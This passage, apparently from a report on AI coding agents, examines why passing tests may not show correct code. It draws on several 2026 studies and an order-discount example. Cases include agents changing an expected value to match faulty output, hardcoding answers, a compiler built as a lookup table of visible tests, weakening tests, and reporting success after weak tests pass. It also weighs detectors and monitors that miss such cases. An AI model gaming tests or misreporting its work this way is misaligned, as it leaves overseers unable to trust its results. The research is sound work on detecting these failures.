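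The test that expects 108 never reaches the other checks because mutation testing requires a suite that passes. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, point out that this requirement removes the tests that expose an existing bug. They had 11 language models write about 101,000 tests for 318 Java methods, each with a faulty and a corrected version. When the models wrote tests from the corrected code, higher mutation scores went with detecting more of the real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). They didn't calculate mutation scores for tests written from the faulty code, and for those tests coverage was only weakly related to bug detection.

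One bug made a text comparison return false for two objects that both contained "abc" but stored it differently. A model wrote a test requiring false when shown the faulty method and a test requiring true when shown the corrected one. Mutation testing on the faulty method would accept the first test and exclude the second.

#### The old code matters

The old-code check can catch the test that expects 120, depending on the project's history. If the earlier version gave no discount, it would also return 120 for this order, so the test would pass on both versions and the check would flag it as redundant. If there was no earlier version, the check accepts almost every test, as Leith's did for new functions.

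#### Old tests on the new code

The reverse check, running the old tests on the new code, is often better at catching copied values. If the project already had a test that expected 108, running it on the new code would reveal the bug, because nobody could have copied its expected value from code that didn't exist yet. The check has to use the tests as they were before the agent edited them. It gives false alarms when the requirements have changed, and it misses behaviour that no old test covers.

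Existing tests can catch failures that an agent's own tests miss. In *TensorBench*, Yan and Kjolstad (2026) gave seven coding agents 199 tasks on a numerical computing library, mostly new features, and asked them to write their own tests. Depending on the agent, 16% to 45% of changes broke at least one existing test. In 19 of the attempts by Codex with GPT-5.5, every test the agent had added passed while an existing one failed.

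#### The empty function

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan et al., 2026) uses the empty-function check to grade agents on 90 test-writing tasks. The agent's tests must pass on working code and fail or crash when the relevant part is replaced with code that does nothing. This is a minimal requirement, and models met it roughly 10 to 15 percentage points more often than they covered every required behaviour on a list written by experienced engineers.

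#### The real dependency

Replacing a double with the real dependency tests the assumptions built into the double. If the real tax service returns 20 and not 0.20, the faulty function charges 2,100 for this order, and the test that expects 120 fails. But this failure reveals only the stub's incorrect rate format. Once somebody makes the function convert percentages to fractions, it returns 120 again and the test passes, even though the function still doesn't apply the discount. The check also raises false alarms when the real service is slow or offline.

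### Adding tests until the mutants die

Mutation testing can also improve a suite when an agent is given the surviving mutants and asked to write tests that kill them. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) measured the benefit in an experiment whose plan was public before it began.

1. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a test suite for a Python module. Otterson saved 20 such suites, five for each of four modules.
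2. A mutation tool listed the mutants that each suite missed.
3. A second model, the critic, received the list and wrote more tests. This continued for up to four rounds, or until two rounds in a row killed nothing new.
4. Each new test had to pass twice on the unmodified code. The program discarded tests that failed there as having a wrong oracle.

When Claude Sonnet 5 was also the critic, the added tests killed an average of 78% of the surviving mutants (95% interval 59% to 94%). The average ranged from 50% in one module to 99% in another. Each additional kill cost about 2.4 cents.

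In an earlier experiment in the same study, one project's existing test suite killed none of 255 mutants in one module because no test loaded that module. Mutation testing is very good at revealing this kind of gap.

The procedure can also make matters worse when the code is faulty. Suppose the suite for the faulty `order_total` has no test at exactly 100, so the mutant with `>= 100` survives. The critic has to write a test that passes on the current code and fails on this mutant. The two versions differ only for a subtotal of exactly 100, so the test has to accept the undiscounted total and reject the discounted one, which for prices of 60 and 40 means accepting 120 and rejecting 108. Such a test enforces the bug, and step 4 would discard a correct test. It is safer to use this mutant as a reason to ask somebody who knows the shop's rules whether an order of exactly 100 should get the discount.

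Otterson also tested whether a critic from another company, GPT-5.6 Terra, would do better. The first analysis found an enormous advantage (p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶), but nearly all of it arose because the program had mistakenly cut off Claude's longer replies at 16,000 tokens and recorded them as killing no mutants. After the correction, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.0625). In the later experiment with the saved suites, GPT-5.6 Terra killed 18 percentage points more of the surviving mutants. However, 39 of its 66 extra kills came from a single case in which a formatting error and another length limit had wiped out Claude's work, so the evidence that using another company's critic helps is weak.

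### The agent's log

The most suspicious pattern in a log is a failing test that passes after the agent copies the actual value into the expected value. For example, a test expects 108 and gets 120, and the agent changes 108 to 120 without changing the function. A program can search for this by checking whether a new expected value matches the actual value in the last failure message. The same search works for fixtures and stubs edited right after a failure.

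The pattern shows where the new value came from, but not whether it is right. If the project's test wrongly expected 120 and the agent corrected the discount, the log contains the same steps with the numbers reversed. Accepting a changed snapshot after a deliberate redesign also produces this pattern.

The search misses an agent whose first expected value already matches the faulty function's output. The agent may have read the function and worked out that it returns 120, or run it in a scratch file before writing the test. Monperrus looked for values that first appeared in any program output, which catches a value taken from a scratch run but not one worked out by reading the code.

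*TestJack* (2026), which audits coding benchmarks, has a checklist that includes log patterns such as repeated failures followed by a small, sudden edit that handles only the tested case. It treats this evidence as "supporting only, never primary". That seems right, since an honest agent can also fail several times before finding a small fix. The possible results are "clean", "suspicious", "confirmed" and "unavailable", so a missing log doesn't count as "clean".

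### Held-out tests, file checks and model judges

Gabor and colleagues compared three detectors on the contest problems described earlier. The first flagged any solution that passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out test, which the agent never saw. The second flagged any edit to the testing files. The third was a language model that read the problem and the finished solution and judged whether the solution was legitimate. The table combines the results for clear and ambiguous problems.

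| Detector | Attempts checked | Reward hacks caught | Other alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 462 | 7 of 14 | 3 partial solutions, 4 honest mistakes |
| Edits to testing files | 462 | 1 of 14 | 5 deletions after the tests had passed |
| GPT-5 as judge | 308, from Codex and Claude Code | 10 of 12 | 3 |

Held-out tests missed half of the cases. In four of these, the solution passed both the visible and the held-out tests, and in the other three it failed even the visible ones. Three of Claude Code's partial solutions also passed every test, because the tests for that problem covered too little.

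File checks caught so little because 13 of the 14 agents' hacks stored answers in the solution, which leaves the testing files alone. This also makes the comparison less informative about tautological tests, where the tests are fitted to the code, because it mostly measures how well the detectors find code fitted to the tests.

GPT-5 did best, with two misses, both involving a problem with an incorrect test case, which the judge never saw. Two of its false alarms were programs that calculated the right answer and then matched the number of decimal places the tests required. Five other models missed two or three cases each, and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed six. People reviewed the flagged attempts but only spot-checked the rest, so these totals might not include a hack that every method missed. Gabor and colleagues expect judges to do worse on large projects than on short contest problems,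 as Zhong and colleagues found.

#### Judging the tests themselves

Yan and Kjolstad had two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, judge the tests in all 1,393 attempts on their tasks. The models looked for added tests that pass no matter what the code does, weakened existing tests, and other problems. Each percentage is the share of attempts with at least one such test.

| Model behind the agent | Attempts with a verdict | Vacuous new test | Weakened old test |
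|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 199 | 7.0% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 138 | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 199 | 0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 196 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 188 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 112 | 17.9% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 141 | 25.5% | 1.4% |

The differences between rows are less reliable than they look because the models were not all judged under the same rule. To keep a judge from favouring its own work, GPT-5.5 alone judged Opus 4.7's attempts, and Opus 4.7 alone judged GPT-5.5's. For the other five models, an attempt got a verdict only if both judges agreed, which excluded 87 of Gemini's 199 attempts. If the judges disagreed mainly about borderline tests, this rule would lower the rate for Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7.

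The judges often disagreed. Their overall verdicts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.37, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the whole audit cost only about $650, or 23 cents per judgement.

The judges' instructions would also let through the test that expects 120. Under those instructions, a test can't be called vacuous if it checks a value that depends on the code, as this one does. The examples of weakened tests include deleted assertions and looser tolerances, but not replacing one exact value with another. The judges aren't told to check whether an expected value is correct. A judge could try to do so by working out the total from the shop's rules, preferably without seeing the code or the test's own number.

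### An expectation from another source

Working out the expected value independently exposes one that was copied from the code's output. The shop's rules give 108 for the prices 60 and 40, but the test expects 120, so somebody has to explain the difference. The independent value can come from an older test, a separately written program, a user's bug report, or a person working from the specification.

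In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale to find incorrect programs that AtCoder, a programming contest site, had accepted.

1. A coding agent read a problem and one accepted solution, then wrote difficult test inputs. It never saw the site's tests or the programs under audit.
2. Eight accepted solutions by different people ran on each input, and the output they agreed on became the expected value.
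3. A separate program, written from the problem statement, rejected inputs that the rules didn't allow. An order with a negative price, for example, would prove nothing about `order_total` if the shop never has negative prices.
4. Where the expected output was in dispute, a slow program that tried every possibility settled it.

Using Codex to write the inputs, the researchers found 589 faulty programs among 20,375 that the site had accepted, or 2.9%.

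Independent authors also sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. The method first produced 729 repeatable disagreements. When the researchers took the majority answer from 80 accepted solutions instead of eight, it matched the supposedly faulty program's answer in 125 cases, so they withdrew those findings. Of those 125, 123 came from one problem. Another 15 disagreements were only rounding differences.

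A shop usually has only one implementation of `order_total`, unlike a contest problem, which may have hundreds of accepted solutions to compare. A second agent can write another version from the specification, but it may misread the discount rule in the same way. For most projects, it is more practical for a person to work out the expected values for a few cases where a mistake is likely, such as orders just below, at and just above 100. This catches copied values only in those cases, and the person can also make mistakes.

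### How many alarms are right

Even an accurate detector can be wrong in most of its alarms if the problem is rare. Suppose agents tamper with the tests in 4% of changes, close to the 3.7% that the Qwen team found in its training logs. A check catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 changes:

| | Tampered | Not tampered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 36 | 48 | 84 |
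| Not flagged | 4 | 912 | 916 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The share of alarms that are right is

(0.90 × 0.04) / (0.90 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.96) = 36/84 ≈ 43%

The check is useful for deciding which changes to review. A reviewer can read 84 changes instead of 1,000 and find 36 of the 40 tampered ones. About 0.4% of the unflagged changes are tampered with, compared with 4% of all changes. Automatically rejecting every flagged change would block more honest changes (48) than tampered ones (36).

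The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the check wrongly flagged only 1% of honest changes, about 79% of its alarms would be right. Real judges vary this much. GPT-5's results on the contest problems amount to 10 correct alarms out of 13, or 77%. According to Gabor and colleagues, METR's detector missed the same share of cases, 16.7%, but wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest attempts at longer and more complex tasks. METR found 18 reward hacks in 789 attempts, and at those rates about 15 out of 50 alarms, or 30%, would be correct.

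A second check on the flagged changes helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. With the same accuracy and independent errors, it would keep about 32 of the 36 correct alarms and only two or three of the 48 false ones, so about 93% of the remaining alarms would be right. However, the two checks together would catch 81% of the tampering, down from 90% with the first check alone. Two language models reading the same diff may well make the same mistakes, which would reduce the benefit. Comparing the flagged expected value with one worked out from the specification is a better second check, because it doesn't depend on how suspicious the edit looks.

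## What a passing test suite can tell an overseer

A reviewer who approves an agent's change, a server that merges changes automatically and a training process that hands out rewards all have to judge code they didn't write. When they rely on passing tests, they make the same inference:

1. The suite passes.
2. The suite expresses what the user wanted.
3. The agent did not shape the suite to fit its code.
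4. So the code probably does what the user wanted.

In the order-total example, the inference fails if the agent reports a pass without running anything, if the suite has no order of exactly 100, or if the agent changes the expected total from 108 to 120.

### The suite passes

This premise is the easiest to check. An agent's report of a pass is only text, but a server can rerun the suite on a clean copy of the project. It should also compare the list of tests that ran with the previous list, because a suite also passes if somebody has deleted or skipped the failing test.

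The program that runs the tests can be wrong too. After their experiment with 46 planted faults, Sion and April discovered that their program called every test function without arguments. Tests that needed arguments therefore failed on every version of the code, including the correct one. This accounted for 282 of the 323 tests they counted as invalid. They noticed only because an agent refused to change its correct code and explained the error. A mistake that made every test pass would have been harder to spot, since nobody would have had a reason to complain.

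### The suite expresses what the user wanted

The benchmark SWE-bench Verified isolates this premise well because human developers wrote its tests and agents don't see them. If a wrong solution passes, the tests are incomplete. Its tasks are also unusually clean. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), three annotators rated each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept the 500 without major problems.

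Many solutions that pass their original tests fail more thorough ones. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing solutions (19.8%) from 30 leading agents. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an auditor wrote new tests to distinguish each passing solution from the developers' own fix, and overturned the passing verdict for 26.8% of them.

Both audits use the developers' fix as the standard, so they may have rejected some valid alternatives. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the first version of the strengthened tests in *SWE-ABS* depended on details of the developers' fix in 53 of the 500 tasks. The researchers revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation.

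The original tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI examined 138 tasks, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently, and found serious problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes one such task. The issue asks for type hints to appear in diagrams, but the tests require a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions.

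An incomplete suite is still useful. Between 73% and 80% of the passing solutions survived the two audits. The Bayes calculation given earlier shows that a pass raises confidence in the code whenever wrong code fails more often than right code. A reviewer can combine that evidence with what they learn from reading the change.

A training process usually can't detect when a test result is wrong, so every error affects what the model learns. *The Verification Horizon* explains that a false pass rewards the wrong behaviour and a false failure penalises the right one. Its Qwen team wants rewards that are easy to produce, faithful to the user's intent and hard to exploit, and argues that tests aren't faithful enough because they cover only a small part of that intent. The team used an automated judge to remove tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, which were much more common among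 tasks the model had never solved. Training on the filtered set improved results on two benchmarks and left them about the same on a third.

### The agent did not shape the suite to fit its code

An agent that writes its own tests can easily make this premise false without intending to cheat. Konstantinou and colleagues found that when models can see faulty code, they write tests that catch fewer of its faults.

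But an agent can also write good tests for its own code. In Sion and April's experiment, the agent's programs passed every hidden test in all 15 runs, and its own tests caught 85.1% of the planted faults. The programs were small, and each had ten precisely worded requirements, which probably helped.

A pass is also weaker evidence if the agent has shaped its code to fit the suite. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far visible tests overstate success on 30 much larger tasks, from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agents received a specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checked one feature. Held-out tests combined the same features. For a database, one visible test might check joining two tables and another grouping rows, while a held-out test does both in one query. The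 overstatement, or gap, is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Partial C compiler from earlier in the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| C compiler written by Claude Opus 4.6 under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

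The first compiler was a 2,900-line table of the visible test programs and their correct outputs. The same run had already produced a real, though incomplete, compiler. The search program kept the table because it compared versions only by their scores on the visible tests.

Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their gaps varied widely, and stronger models tended to have smaller ones. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size, though the fit was loose (R² = 0.21). Giving agents more attempts to improve their code did not reliably close the gap.

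Adding combined tests to the visible suite cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but it raised the gap on the C compiler by 25 points and barely changed several others.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong. Combining features is harder than implementing them one at a time, so an agent can fail the held-out tests after an honest attempt. In their own inspection, they found few deliberate exploits and many more features that worked only in isolation. Whatever its cause, the gap shows how badly someone who saw only the visible results would have overestimated the program.

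The supervised compiler had a different weakness. It passed all of the more than 900 C programs in the well-known suite its developer used, but it also accepted many invalid programs, such as one that defines the same variable twice. Nobody had cheated, but the suite contains only valid programs, so it didn't test whether the compiler rejected invalid ones, as a C compiler should.

### Many passes from one source

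A thousand passing tests can be much stronger evidence than ten, but only if some of the tests can catch mistakes that others miss.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied this question for programs. Twelve models solved 224 contest-style problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, independent failures would overlap on

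expected shared failures = F₁ × F₂ / T

Two programs that each fail 4 of 20 tests should therefore share 0.8 failures on average. For a typical problem, about 66% of the pairs shared significantly more failures than expected. On edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, the figure was 72%. Part of this overlap may arise because some tests are harder than others, which the formula does not account for.

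The researchers then let several programs vote on each answer. They measured the share of the possible benefit that voting achieved:

effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability alone) / (reliability expected if failures were independent − average reliability alone)

A single program solved a problem completely 88% of the time, and a vote among five raised that to 91%. Effectiveness was 0.44, which implies that five independent programs would have reached roughly 95%. When all five came from the same model, effectiveness was only 0.24. Even the best pair of models (97%) did slightly worse than the stronger of the two alone (98%).

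Programs that fail different tests may still share a mistake. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs had 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most contained the same error about how values were arranged on a grid.

These results concern programs and mostly older models, so applying them to tests is a plausible inference. Suppose an agent misreads "at least 100" as "more than 100" and tests `order_total` at fifty subtotals. Forty-nine tests expect the right total, and the one at exactly 100 wrongly expects 120. All fifty pass on the faulty function, and the forty-nine correct tests provide no evidence about the case where it fails.

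### Other signals that an agent can write

Overseers also rely on coverage reports, stored baselines, logs and status summaries. Like a passing test suite, each of these is evidence of good work only if bad work would have been less likely to produce the same result. These signals differ in how easily they can mislead and in how well researchers have measured this.

| Signal | How it can look good when the work is wrong | Evidence about agents |
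|---|---|---|
| Status summary | The agent reports success after its own weak tests pass | Measured |
| Coverage report | A test runs a faulty line without checking the result | Researchers have measured coverage, but not attempts to inflate it |
| Stored baseline | The agent records a new baseline from the faulty program | Inferred mainly from snapshots and golden files |
| Log | The program prints "order saved" before the save fails | Inferred |

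The most direct evidence concerns status summaries. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents often submitted faulty work as complete, and that the next request then failed about twice as often as one that started from working code. The agents' later work fixed only 14% to 33% of the test failures. Asking an agent for a second opinion hardly helped, since agents judged finished code correctly only 53% of the time.

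Coverage is harder to fake because a tool calculates it, although an agent might be able to edit the settings that exclude files. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) ran projects' test suites with and without the tests that agents had added or edited. Among changes to both code and tests, the agents' tests increased coverage of the changed lines in only 36% of Java cases and 22% of Python cases. In Java, existing tests often covered all the changed lines already. In Python, three-quarters of the changes with no increase added new tests, but those tests did not cover the lines the agents had changed.

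The presence of new tests is weak evidence that anyone has tested the change. Low coverage is more informative than high coverage, because a test can't detect a fault in a line it never runs.

### The case for ordinary tests

Human programmers also write code and its tests together, and their tests are still useful. Different programmers also make the same mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues attribute the correlated failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment partly to programmers interpreting ambiguous specifications the same way. Dismissing agents' tests because they lack independence would be unreasonable, since most human tests lack it too.

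However, people require more independent checking when failure would have serious consequences. Sion and April point to DO-178C, an aircraft software standard that requires more independence as the risk increases. A tool that formats text doesn't need the same checks as one that controls who can read medical records.

An existing regression suite also avoids the problem of copied values, as long as the agent doesn't change it and the old behaviour was right. Cuadron and Gupta's results suggest that whether the starting code works matters more than who wrote it. When the earlier code had passed hidden tests, agents completed the next request almost as often on agents' code as on human code, with a difference of at most four points for any model.

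The main limitation is that existing tests may run little of the new code. Dipongkor and colleagues found that they covered 61.5% of the lines agents changed in Java but only 27.0% in Python. In almost two-thirds of the Python changes, they covered none of the changed lines. This is partly unavoidable, since a new feature has no existing tests. The suite can still show that the old features work, but somebody has to specify what the new one should do.

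### Arrangements that keep the check independent

An overseer can protect the tests, get the expected values from someone other than the agent, or make it easier to check where those values came from. The table shows whether each measure would deal with each of three ways the order-total test can come to expect 120.

| Arrangement | Agent changes 108 to 120 in an old test | Agent copies 120 into a new test | Agent misreads the discount rule |
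|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only tests and fixtures | Prevents it | No | Only if an old test covers the case |
| Separate author for the tests | Only if the agent can't edit them | Yes | If the second author reads the rule correctly |
| Held-out tests | Yes, if they include an order of exactly 100 | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if their author reads the rule correctly |
| Human approval of expected values | If the person checks the rule | If approval covers new values too | If the person checks the rule |
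| Record of where each value came from | Makes it easier to find | Makes it easier to find | No |

#### Read-only tests and fixtures

The simplest way to stop agents from passing by editing tests is to restore the original test files before the run used to judge their code. When Zhong and colleagues did this, agents could still solve ordinary problems, and their main remaining way to cheat was to write special cases into the code.

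Making tests read-only also prevents agents from making legitimate updates. If the task is to rename a field, the old test will fail until someone with permission changes it. The experiment didn't measure this problem because the benchmark's tests already matched the finished task. The restriction also has to cover stubs, fixtures, snapshots and test settings. New features still need new tests, and a read-only rule can't make those tests independent.

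#### Separate authors for code and tests

Sion and April tested this arrangement in a preregistered study. A verifier in a fresh conversation first wrote tests from the specification, then read the code and added more. It caught 95.4% of the planted faults, while the agent's own tests caught 85.1%. Most of the verifier's catches came from the tests it wrote before seeing the code, and writing those tests also exposed gaps in the specifications.

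The verifier used about 126,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) for a typical service, in addition to the work of building the service. Up to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests wrongly rejected correct behaviour. Even after correcting for errors in the program that ran the tests, an automatic rule that blocks a release after one failure would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs with this verifier, so somebody would have to review each block. Because the agent never produced a faulty program, the experiment couldn't measure how many real mistakes the rule would stop.

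Roy (2026), in *The Kitchen Loop*, describes a variation in which the agent that wrote the code also writes step-by-step instructions for trying it as a user. A second agent follows them without seeing the code and may not edit the product. Roy introduced this check after 38 tests passed on a service that accepted jobs and then failed every one. The failure had gone unnoticed because nobody had ever started the service and sent it a request. Following the instructions would probably expose a failure that obvious. But the first agent still supplies the expected results, so it could write 120 in the instructions as easily as in a test. Roy reports on his own projects without a comparison group, so his experience doesn't show how much the second agent helps.

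#### Held-out tests

Held-out tests can reveal gaps in the visible tests and code written to fit those tests. *SpecBench* used held-out tests to measure the problem, but a project could use them to decide whether to accept a change. Developers would then have to write and maintain a second suite and prevent the agent from accessing it.

The tests also have to be fair. *Relic* (2026) states that developers may hide test cases but should not hide requirements. If the specification requires a program to read any valid JSON file, a new JSON file is a fair test, but a file in another format is not.

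Telling agents when they fail held-out tests helps them repair their code, but it also reveals information about the tests. Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed and allowed one repair after each failure. The share of 20-request chains that ended with working code rose from 51% to 59%, although 3 to 9 percentage points more chains had a test that broke along the way. Agents repaired a tenth to a third of the mistakes they had missed when told only of the failure, and a quarter to a half when told which test had failed. Naming the test also gives an agent something to fit its code to, so a project that repeatedly names failing tests may need fresh ones for its final decision.

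#### Human approval

A person who knows the shop's rules can reject a snapshot that changes from 108 to 120. Projects recommend this kind of review, but nobody has measured how many wrong snapshots it stops. At the 8.2% rate that Fujita and colleagues found in 2023, a team with 500 agent commits a week would have about 41 snapshot updates to review, some of them hundreds of lines long, and a tired reviewer may approve them all.

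Sion and April suggest approving the requirements instead, and the evidence each one needs, before the agent writes any code. The amount of reading then depends on the number of requirements, not the amount of code. Their experiment didn't test this part of the proposal.

#### A record of where each expected value came from

A short note beside each test could record that 108 comes from the discount rule, or that a receipt's layout was copied from current output that nobody has checked. A reviewer could then treat the first test as evidence of correctness and use the second only to detect changes. Sion and April propose a similar report that links each requirement to its evidence and lists what remains unverified.

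Having the agent write the notes takes little effort, but then the agent controls them too. It could write "from the discount rule" beside 120 even if it copied that number from its code's output. A person can check a random sample of the notes by working out the values again. If one note in ten is wrong, checking 20 will find at least one mistake about 88% of the time. Nobody seems to have tested whether such notes help reviewers catch more faults.
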